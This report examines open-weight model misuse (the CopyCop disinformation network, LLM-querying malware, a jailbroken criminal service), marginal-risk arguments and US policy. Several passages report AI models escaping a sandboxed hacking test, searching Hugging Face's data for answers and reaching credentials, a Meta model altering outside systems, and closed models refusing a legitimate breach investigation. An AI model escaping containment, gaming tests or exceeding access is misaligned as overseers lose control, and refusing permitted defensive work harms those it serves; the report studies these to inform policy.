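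During GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI shared the model with terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, who fine-tuned it on extremist writing. Middlebury concluded that language models could serve as "potent generators of ideologically consistent extremist content". A follow-up paper, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), adds that GPT-2 could produce convincing manifestos for four ideologies, faster and in greater volume than human-run disinformation campaigns. It also notes that tuning took hours without first-rate hardware, and that a model tuned for one ideology could not easily switch to another. Even if a manifesto is convincing, it may not recruit anyone.

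Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) made a broader forecast in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a study of covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience's opinions. The team came from OpenAI, Georgetown University and Stanford University, and drew on a workshop with 30 specialists.

Goldstein and colleagues expected that if some providers restricted their models, propagandists would move to equally good models with looser rules. Propagandists could also fine-tune a public model, which the researchers thought was beyond most individuals at the time but feasible for any state and for many companies and wealthy people. Or they could hire marketing firms to run their campaigns, since providers would probably accept those firms as customers for their legitimate work.

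The forecast includes a simple comparison of costs. Suppose a campaign needs *n* usable posts and pays its staff an hourly wage *w*. A person can write *H* posts an hour or check *R* posts an hour. A share *p* of the model's posts are usable, and each post costs *c* to generate. Then

cost by hand = *n* × *w*/*H*

cost with a model = (*n*/*p*) × (*c* + *w*/*R*).

If staff earn $10 an hour and can write 10 posts in that time, each post costs $1. If they can check 100 posts an hour instead, each check costs 10 cents. With a model that gets one post in five right, they would check five posts on average for each good one, so a good post would cost 50 cents if generating text costs almost nothing.

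With a downloaded model, *c* is little more than the price of electricity, so most of the remaining cost is wages for people who check the output.

In October 2019, when Idaho asked for public comments on changes to its Medicaid health programme, a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 as though they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers later could not tell the GPT-2 comments from comments by people. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned a public model on posts from the message board 4chan and used it to post there more than 30,000 times in three days.

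Goldstein and colleagues left open whether operators who switched to open models would lose any capability, and whether fine-tuning could make up for a model's small size. They also pointed out that propagandists might have little use for much better models if their campaigns mainly needed many short posts.

### CopyCop's private model

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, is the clearest case so far of an influence operation running an open model itself. The security company Recorded Future counted more than 300 new CopyCop websites in the first nine months of 2025 (*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, 2025). Most posed as local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France and Germany. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence (the GRU) and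 the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation. Several other research groups have broadly confirmed the company's account of the network's aims, targets and websites.

The evidence that CopyCop runs its own models is fairly strong. Dougan told French journalists in June 2025 that he ran his own models, and a script visible in the broadcast used a program for running models locally. Recorded Future also found a login page for such a system on a website linked to him. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU helped pay for the servers.

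Recorded Future is less certain which model CopyCop uses. Its best guess is one of two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that other people had modified to stop it refusing requests and then published. One clue is an article in which the generated text gives January 2023 as the end of the model's training data. The Llama model's training data ends in March 2023, but the dates models generate for this are often wrong.

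Dougan seems to have wanted a model with different opinions as well as fewer refusals. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models trained in the West. Two years earlier, Goldstein and colleagues had forecast something close to this, with a state-backed group tuning a public model for its own purposes.

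The results were often poor. CopyCop used its model mainly to rewrite articles from real news outlets, and some of the published versions still contained the model's messages to its operator. One supposed exclusive about Russian attack plans ended with a note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise. Another article included a message that the source text was unclear and a request for more context. Recorded Future suspects that removing refusals made the model worse at following instructions, though a small model from 2024 might have made such mistakes anyway. Nobody seems to have read these articles before they went online, so CopyCop apparently saved on checking, the largest remaining expense in the cost formula.

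Generating articles in bulk takes little computing. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, CopyCop published over 19,000 articles a month in an earlier phase. If an 8-billion-parameter model reads and writes 2,000 tokens per article, producing them would take 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 2,000 × 19,000, or about 6 × 10^17, FLOP. A single A100 chip running at a tenth of its top speed would finish in five and a half hours. At half an hour per article, the same work would take about 60 full-time writers a month.

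### Finding an audience

CopyCop's rewritten news mostly serves to make a fake outlet look real until the operators want to publish a story of their own. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise probably prepares most of these stories, which typically rely on forged documents, deepfake videos or fake interviews with supposed whistleblowers. Pro-Russian influencers then spread the stories on social media. Recorded Future found two influencers posting identical text within 20 minutes of each other.

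Of the 35 American-themed websites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or received a mention on social media. The other 29 had only republished other outlets' news. The model also let CopyCop publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili for the first time, but websites in those languages still need to attract readers.

Recorded Future reports that the network's targeted stories regularly get high engagement and have sometimes entered mainstream political debate. It attributes this to the stories themselves and the influencers, so a better text generator would mainly improve the part of the operation that attracts the fewest readers. Engagement also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, because people share stories they already agree with or want to mock.

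Experiments that measure persuasion more directly suggest that text from older models was already almost as persuasive as human writing. Goldstein and colleagues cite one in which propaganda articles by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. In another, researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. The legislators answered both kinds equally often on some topics, and GPT-3's slightly less often on others.

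If a model from 2020 could nearly match human propagandists, later models may add little to ordinary articles and emails unless they can write far more persuasively than people. They could add more in conversation, where a chatbot can respond to each person's objections. Goldstein and colleagues thought this might become an important method, and cited a study in which a chatbot influenced people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They were unsure whether tailoring text to each reader would be worth the effort. In 2025, CopyCop still depended on websites and influencers, and Recorded Future judged that CopyCop's methods had improved only marginally.

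### Malware and criminal services

Hackers have also used open models, in one known case as part of the malware itself. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware in phishing emails to government officials. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, describes it as the first known malware to query language models as part of its attack, and attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government.

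Google calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL. It posed as an image generator while sending requests in the background to a language model through a service run by Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* identifies the model as Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which wrote one-line Windows commands for the malware to run.

Although the weights were public, APT28 used a hosted copy of the model, so the hosting service could have blocked the requests once it knew about them. Experienced hackers could have written such short commands in advance, but generating them during the attack may make malware harder to recognise, because the commands can differ from one victim to the next.

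Other malware does something similar with a closed model. In February 2026, Google described HONESTCUE, a malware family whose developers experimented with using Google's own Gemini to write code for the next stage of an attack. The same report covers Xanthorox, a tool sold to criminals as an independent model that actually ran on commercial services whose safeguards the sellers had found ways around. Criminals evidently like the idea of a private model, but the sellers may have found that using commercial ones gave better results, or was just easier than running their own.

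Fraud is harder to trace to a particular model, because a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. Xanthorox, for example, was advertised as using private models but used closed ones, so anyone who believed the advertising would have attributed its misuse to the wrong kind of model.

### What the companies can see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on people who misuse their services, and these contain many more cases than the public record on open models. Much of that difference may be because companies can monitor their own services, while developers usually can't see how people use a model they have downloaded.

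| Operation or tool | Model | Who could see the requests |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Probably an altered Llama 3, run privately | Only its operators |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face | The hosting service |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Google |
| Xanthorox | Commercial models | The companies selling access to them |

Suppose that 100 criminal operations use closed models and another 100 run open models privately. If providers catch 30% of the first group and outside investigators catch 3% of the second, the published record will contain 30 cases involving closed models and three involving open ones. A reader could wrongly conclude that criminals use closed models ten times as often as open ones. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so nobody can reliably correct for this bias.

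Investigators can still detect private use in other ways. Google's analysts learned of PROMPTSTEAL from the malware itself, although it used a competitor's model through another company's service. Recorded Future tracked CopyCop through its websites, public statements and mistakes in its articles. These methods work best on operations that leave public traces, and less well on someone who uses a private model to draft messages to a few victims.

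The providers' reports are good evidence that some attackers keep using closed services even though they risk losing their accounts and could download an open model instead. For them, convenience or better quality seems to outweigh the risk. Goldstein and colleagues argued in 2023 that restrictions on closed models could still raise propagandists' costs as long as those models were clearly better than the public ones. That advantage shrinks as open models improve and is probably already small for simple tasks such as rewriting news.

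### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so people can read a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. Someone who works out the original flaw from the fix can attack anyone still waiting for the update. Until recently, few people had the skill to do this quickly.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would need only one click from the victim. In June, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. The two results do not show which model is better, because Epoch AI counted releases and Anthropic counted individual fixes.

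They do suggest that this ability spread within months. Mythos Preview was not one of Anthropic's public models. The company found that its public models could also build some of these attacks, but only after it had switched off their safeguards. Anyone has been able to run GLM-5.3 privately since August. Epoch AI's research does not show that criminals have done the same, but it is the strongest evidence in the record that open weights have given many more people access to a dangerous ability. A single criminal could also afford the $1,000 price.

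### The Hugging Face intrusion

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent spread through several groups of machines over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agent had tampered with the public models on its website.

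Investigators wanted language models to help them reconstruct an attack from a record of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading closed models, but the record was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused a large part of the work.

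The investigators then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face says this kind of analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures" on closed services. The company's business depends on people sharing open models, so it has an interest in such stories, but its caveat about safety measures makes its account more credible.

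When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know whether the attacker had used an open or a closed model. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Forlini explains that they had been taking a hacking test in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They found a way out and searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. OpenAI (2026) has since asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

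So an open model helped investigate damage done by closed ones. The case also shows that a closed developer can overlook misconduct on its own machines. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff first saw signs of it on the weekend of 18 July, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

The open model let Hugging Face avoid both the safeguards on closed models and the need to send sensitive data to another company. Providers of closed models could easily match the first advantage by approving trusted defenders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them, much as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for their models most capable of hacking. But the defender would still have to send stolen credentials and details of its network to the provider during an emergency. A firm that can't do that needs a model on its own machines and the hardware to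 run it.

GLM-5.2's weak safeguards barely hindered government hacking tests, and they also help attackers. CAISI found that they block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the US models it used for comparison. Anyone, including Hugging Face, could use the model without proving their identity.

### How much harm open models added

The harm added by open models depends on what the same people would have done without them. By that measure, the added harm looks small for both CopyCop and APT28. CopyCop would probably still exist. It was publishing 19,000 articles a month before the first public reports that it ran its own models, and its most widely shared stories depend on forgeries and influencers. Running a private model mainly protects it from account bans and makes it easier to add new languages. APT28 could have tried a closed model for PROMPTSTEAL, as the makers of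 HONESTCUE did, or written the commands by hand.

That estimate covers only the cases that came to light. Unedited articles and a television interview helped expose CopyCop, and a more careful group with a better model would leave fewer such traces. The models in these cases were also fairly weak. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder both came out in 2024, and CopyCop and APT28 used them only for work that a competent person could do. GLM-5.3 can do work that used to require a scarce expert, but its weights had been public for only about two months when Epoch AI published the Firefox study. The small amount of harm documented from older models is therefore weak evidence about what people will do with newer ones.

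## Deciding whether to release a model when rivals are close behind

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to estimate how much harm the release would add. A short lag before others have something similar is not enough to show that the added harm would be small, though people who favour publishing often argue that it is.

### Marginal risk

The harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, brought the idea into the debate over open models and set out six steps for estimating it:

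1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences against the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They used these steps to check seven earlier studies, each on a different threat, such as phishing or biological weapons. Six were incomplete, so on their own they could not show that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

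Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk of two threats themselves. They judged it low for automated searches for security flaws, since attackers and defenders had long had other tools for this, and the researchers knew of no criminals who had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photo editors could already produce such images, but open image generators let people without any skill make them of a particular person, and victims had already come forward. They made the judgement on hacking in early 2024, long before GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into attacks, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

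The answer can differ for each group of users. Suppose a lab is considering whether to publish a model that is better at hacking than any open one:

| Group | What they could do without the release | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Government hacking units that have a comparable model | Use that model | Little |
| Skilled criminals | Use older open models, or try to get past a closed model's safeguards | Stronger attacks, with no account to lose |
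| Unskilled criminals | Buy ready-made tools | New kinds of attack, once someone packages the model for them |
| Defenders with sensitive data | Use older open models, or ask a closed provider for special access | Better analysis on their own machines |
| Other businesses | Use older open models, or pay for a closed one | Lower costs and more control |

The last two rows show that benefits, like harms, should be judged by what a release adds to what is already available. A hospital that could do almost as well with last month's open model gains little from a new one. Comparing a release's marginal risk with the total benefits of open models would favour publishing almost anything. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework cannot settle release decisions by itself, because it has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk. It also does not cover threats that nobody has thought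 of yet.

Estimates of the harm from releasing a model remain poor. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed ones.

### What a delay is worth

A simple illustration shows what a short lag does and does not imply. Suppose that withholding a model delays public access to its abilities by *L* months, until someone else publishes an equivalent. Each month of delay avoids harm *h* and forgoes benefit *b*, measured in the same unit. Then

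net value of withholding = *L* × (*h* − *b*).

With invented numbers, this gives:

| Delay | Harm 5, benefit 3 a month | Harm 2, benefit 3 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | +24 | −12 |
| 4 months | +8 | −4 |
| 1 month | +2 | −1 |

A shorter lag brings every figure closer to zero but never changes its sign. Whether to withhold depends on whether *h* is larger than *b*, which the lag doesn't affect. If withholding achieves little because rivals are a month behind, publishing now also achieves little, since everyone would have an equivalent model a month later anyway.

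The right value of *L* depends on who is deciding. For a closed lab considering publishing its best model, *L* is roughly how far open models lag behind closed ones, which has averaged about four months this year. For a company that already has the best open model, *L* is the time the next open developer would take to match it.

Nobody knows in advance how long an equivalent model will take to appear (*L*), and the most likely delay can be misleading. If there is an 80% chance that an equivalent appears in three months and a 20% chance that it takes two years, the average delay is 7.2 months. In one past case, open developers took over a year longer to approach GPT-3 than their speed with GPT-2 had suggested.

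This calculation is better for checking an argument than for making the decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to quantify. One alternative it describes is to test how well each option holds up across many possible futures, as planners do for climate and disaster risks.

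### What the sum leaves out

Defenders can use a delay to prevent harm that would otherwise occur after it ends. If the harm prevented is *D*, the value of withholding becomes *L* × (*h* − *b*) + *D*. In the table's second case, a four-month delay has a value of −4 before *D* is added. If defenders use the time to fix flaws that would later have caused harm of 6, the value becomes +2.

*D* can be larger in some fields than in others. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, so defenders could do much less in a few months to prepare for a biological attack. The time also helps little if defenders don't know what is coming or can't use the model to prepare.

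Because a release cannot be undone, testing the model first can also be worth a delay. Suppose a release is worth 20, but there is a 10% chance that the model has an undetected ability that would cause harm of 100. Publishing immediately is worth 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average. If the developer can spend 4 on a delay and a test that always detects the ability, it would publish 90% of the time, for an average of 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14. If the test detects the ability only half the time, the average is 10, the same as publishing immediately.

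Real tests are often inconclusive. Zhang writes that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The calculation also assumes that nobody else will publish a model with the same dangerous ability. If a rival does, the developer's caution only delays the harm.

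Finally, an average harm per month is a poor description of a disaster that needs only one successful attacker. If *n* groups try independently and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each group has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with ten groups and 63% with 1,000. Publishing a model's weights can increase both the number of groups that try and each group's chance of success. Most months would still pass without a disaster, so a quiet period after a release is weak evidence that the release was safe.

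### When a comparable model is already public

If *L* is zero, the simple sum gives zero, and withholding seems pointless. But a second dangerous model can add harm even when it is no more capable than the first. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, list three conditions that would have to hold for misuse to stay the same:

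- Attackers know that the existing model can help them.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions, because a criminal may know only the most famous models or have trouble setting up an open one. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths that an attacker can combine.

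A model can cause harm without an attacker. If it gives dangerous health advice, the damage grows with the number of people who use it, regardless of which rival models are available.

A developer can also misjudge whether a rival's model is comparable. Published scores may exaggerate the rival's abilities, and outsiders may not know about all of its safeguards. Both errors make the developer's own release look safer than it is. If the rival's weights are open, the developer can test the model directly, which makes the comparison more reliable than with a closed model. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

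### The collective problem

Each time a developer releases a model, the next developer can more accurately claim that a comparable model already exists. If ten companies release models in turn and each model adds 2 units of risk, every company can truthfully report an increase of only 2, but together they have added 20.

The marginal risk a developer reports depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the pre-AI baseline, the tenth company in the example would have to report 20. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommends that they state which one.

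A developer can also make its marginal risk look smaller by releasing smaller improvements more often. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. A commenter gives an extreme example of how one company's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is high. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 10% chance of making it safe. The risk of catastrophe is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so each of the three could say that its own project adds less than three percentage points.

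The problem is worse when developers take into account models they only expect rivals to have, as in the argument that "others will have it soon." Two labs with similar unpublished models could each publish because it expects the other to, even though both would have preferred that neither did. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that including competitors' expected models in the baseline could lead every company to behave recklessly, partly because each expects the others to do so.

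Companies have written similar reasoning into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk "would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy allowed a similar adjustment only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and the company announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. These clauses cover safeguards in general, but the same reasoning applies to publishing weights, which gives up many safeguards at once.

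Other industries set risk limits that do not depend on what competitors do. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures preventing a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly recommends that AI developers state the maximum risk they will accept. A stated maximum would prevent small increases in risk from continuing indefinitely, although nobody can yet measure AI risks as precisely as aviation risks.

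### Whether one lab's restraint can work

The usual reply is that one lab cannot solve a collective problem alone. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In its September 2025 policy, Google DeepMind also says that some protections are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model of the kind another considers too dangerous to release.

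The more labs are ready to publish, the less one lab delays the first release by withholding its model. Suppose several labs have comparable models, and each has a 20% chance of publishing in any given month. With two labs, the average wait for the first release is 2.8 months. If one decides never to publish, the wait rises to five months. With ten labs, the same decision lengthens the wait by only about a day.

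The reply is therefore strong for a company in the middle of a crowded field but weak for the leader, whose decision can determine when an ability becomes public. It also depends on the other labs' choices being fixed, but OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 seems to have influenced other groups to hold back their own models, at least for a few months. Restraint is harder to spread now because the groups are companies in competing countries with far more money at stake. Still, a lab that finds restraint useless on its own has a reason to support common rules, and it can't conclude from that uselessness that publishing is safe.

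### The dispute of July 2026

This argument became a public dispute after Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed strongly, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It began with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by 3 August. OpenAI and Google signed within days, leaving Anthropic the only leading US lab that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

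The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition between model developers, and between sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. They say open weights also give customers control over their data and protect them from dependence on one supplier. Their third main argument is that open weights help defenders, who need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The signatories acknowledge that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but say closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing power for startups and researchers.

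Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate businesses. It also would not stop what he fears most, an authoritarian government building the most powerful models for its own use, which it could do without publishing anything. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

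The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. Neither wants a ban, and both want targeted legal and commercial measures against the misuse of distillation, though they may disagree about what counts as misuse. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

They differ most over when to act and whom openness helps. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They support testing but don't ask for it to be compulsory before release. Amodei wants the tests to come first, so that a dangerous ability can trigger action before anyone has used it. His position is stronger here, because waiting for demonstrated harm suits a product its maker can recall, and the signatories acknowledge that modified versions of a published model are hard to reverse.

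The evidence on defence differs by field. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in supports the signatories, but Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to guard them all. He also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term. Amodei's main example is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

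This concern is plausible but has not been confirmed by measurement. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave little more help with biological attacks than the internet did. Models have improved greatly since. According to Zhang, by August 2025 the best ones scored within five percentage points of human experts on a test of troubleshooting in biology labs, though doing well on such a test is still far from carrying out an attack.

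Critics of both sides point to their financial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia profits from every additional model that needs its chips. The Chinese journalist Lü Qian adds in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026) that open models bring business to Microsoft's cloud service and help Meta undercut rivals that charge for access. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry rallies around open models. Is it more than talk?* observes that most big developers keep the weights of their best models hidden. Zhong Junbo's *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (2026) recounts that Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, asked when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software that programs its chips. Other developers replied by listing projects that Nvidia and Microsoft had already opened.

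Anthropic sells access to its models and has never published their weights. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company in his headline of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". He regards distillation as learning rather than theft, and argues that US restrictions would lead developers worldwide to build on other countries' models. Axios reports that critics think Anthropic is poorly placed to object to copying because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. These interests justify checking each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are wrong.

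### Options between publishing and withholding

A developer does not have to choose between publishing the weights at once and keeping the model to itself. Four other options give some people access earlier than others:

| Option | Who gets access first | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Everyone, to smaller versions or a controlled service | The developer can stop if it finds a problem | Early stages may not reveal what attackers could do with the full weights |
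| Access for vetted users | Approved people and organisations | Many benefits arrive without full publication | Vetting is slow, can exclude small groups and makes mistakes |
| Early access for defenders | Organisations that protect important systems | Defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers get the model | Everyone else remains exposed until the fixes reach them |
| Release after a delay | Nobody outside the developer | Simple to carry out | Achieves little unless someone uses the time |

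These options can do better than either extreme. In the illustration with harm of 2 and benefit of 3 a month, withholding the model for four months had a net effect of −4. Suppose vetted access preserves 2 of the 3 units of benefit but lets through 0.5 units of harm. Each month then avoids 1.5 units of harm and forgoes 1 unit of benefit, so the net effect over four months is +2, though poor vetting could easily wipe out that gain.

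Giving vetted users access through a service the developer controls is safer than giving them copies of the weights, as the leak of LLaMA showed. But some users need the weights, for example to keep patients' records on their own machines or to study how the model works. A developer can give these users the weights under strict security, but each copy adds another place from which the weights could leak.

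The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers first offer a model through a closed or restricted service, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient time. This staged release catches some problems, but it mostly shows how people behave while the provider's filters and monitoring are in place, so developers also have to test versions with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues would match the effort to how the model compares with existing ones, with the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for an open release that exceeds the best closed models.

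Giving defenders early access to a model works best against hacking, because a fix can permanently remove a weakness. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, without publishing the weights. Z.ai gave defenders a two-week head start with GLM-5.3. That suits flaws that companies can fix quickly, but not hospital equipment or factory controls that their owners rarely update.

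Whichever of these options it chooses, the developer should decide in advance what would lead it to publish, wait longer or stop. It could tie publication to test results or to defenders completing their most important repairs. If it instead promises to publish as soon as a rival does, its release date will depend on the least cautious company in the field.

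## Laws and policies on open models

A developer can withhold only its own models, while a government can regulate every developer in its jurisdiction. But most of the heavily used open models come from China, and people around the world already have copies. Whether a rule still works under those conditions depends on what it regulates. Some rules cover a model's release, some cover its use or purchase, and others cover the chips and data used to build it. A few aim to help society cope with models that are already public.

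### US federal policy on release

In 2024 the US government decided not to restrict open weights for the time being. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, proposed that officials collect evidence on the models' risks and benefits, including the gap in capability between open and closed models. Officials would compare this evidence with specified thresholds and act when the risks became significant enough. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that this left room to restrict certain powerful models later. CAISI's tests of Chinese models now provide such evidence, but the approach can only guide decisions about models that are not yet public.

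The Trump administration began with an executive order, signed on 2 June 2026, under which federal agencies review new frontier models if the developers agree (Roll Call, 2026). The order, number 14409, also set up a classified government assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

In August, three people familiar with the White House's framework for vetting AI models told Politico that it would not apply to open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework would focus on the hacking risks of top products from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had not published the framework, so the exemption is known only from anonymous sources.

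MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the exemption for open-weight models a mistake and attributes it partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new trade group. He gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a hacking test, the model reached the internet because an outside testing firm had set up the test wrongly, and it then altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt that version from review.

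Opponents of reviewing open models argue that users can remove any safeguards a reviewer has approved. MacCarthy replies that people can remove closed models' safeguards too, but a closed model's provider can respond afterwards. A better answer is that reviewers can test a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss. The result then informs the decision on whether to publish the model at all.

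Reviews of American models don't cover equivalent models published by foreign developers. MacCarthy proposes making compliance a condition of access to the US market for all models, foreign and domestic. That would give Chinese companies with American customers a reason to take part, but a lab that only gives away its weights would have less to lose.

By December the administration was demanding more from AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and describes the administration's current approach as effectively requiring approval before release. If "frontier developers" means the makers of the strongest models, the deadline doesn't apply to most companies that publish weights, because their models trail the frontier. OpenAI and Google, which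 publish some open models alongside closed ones, would need auditors either way.

### Bills in Congress

Three bills would give the government formal powers over advanced models. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first, the FRONTIER Act, in the House, which sent it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Trahan has since revised it. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows in detail how a law can treat open weights.

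Under that text, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. The bill does not forbid this, but if the company already sells access to the model, releasing the weights can count as a "substantial modification", a change large enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The company must then publish a report with the results of its risk assessments, no later than the release. Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

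On marginal risk, the text also lets a developer leave out dangerous information that people could find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The developer therefore can't excuse its model's answers because a rival's model gives the same ones. This would stop developers from claiming, with each release in a series, that the new model adds no risk. A less clear clause counts help with making a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that help from any downloadable model is public.

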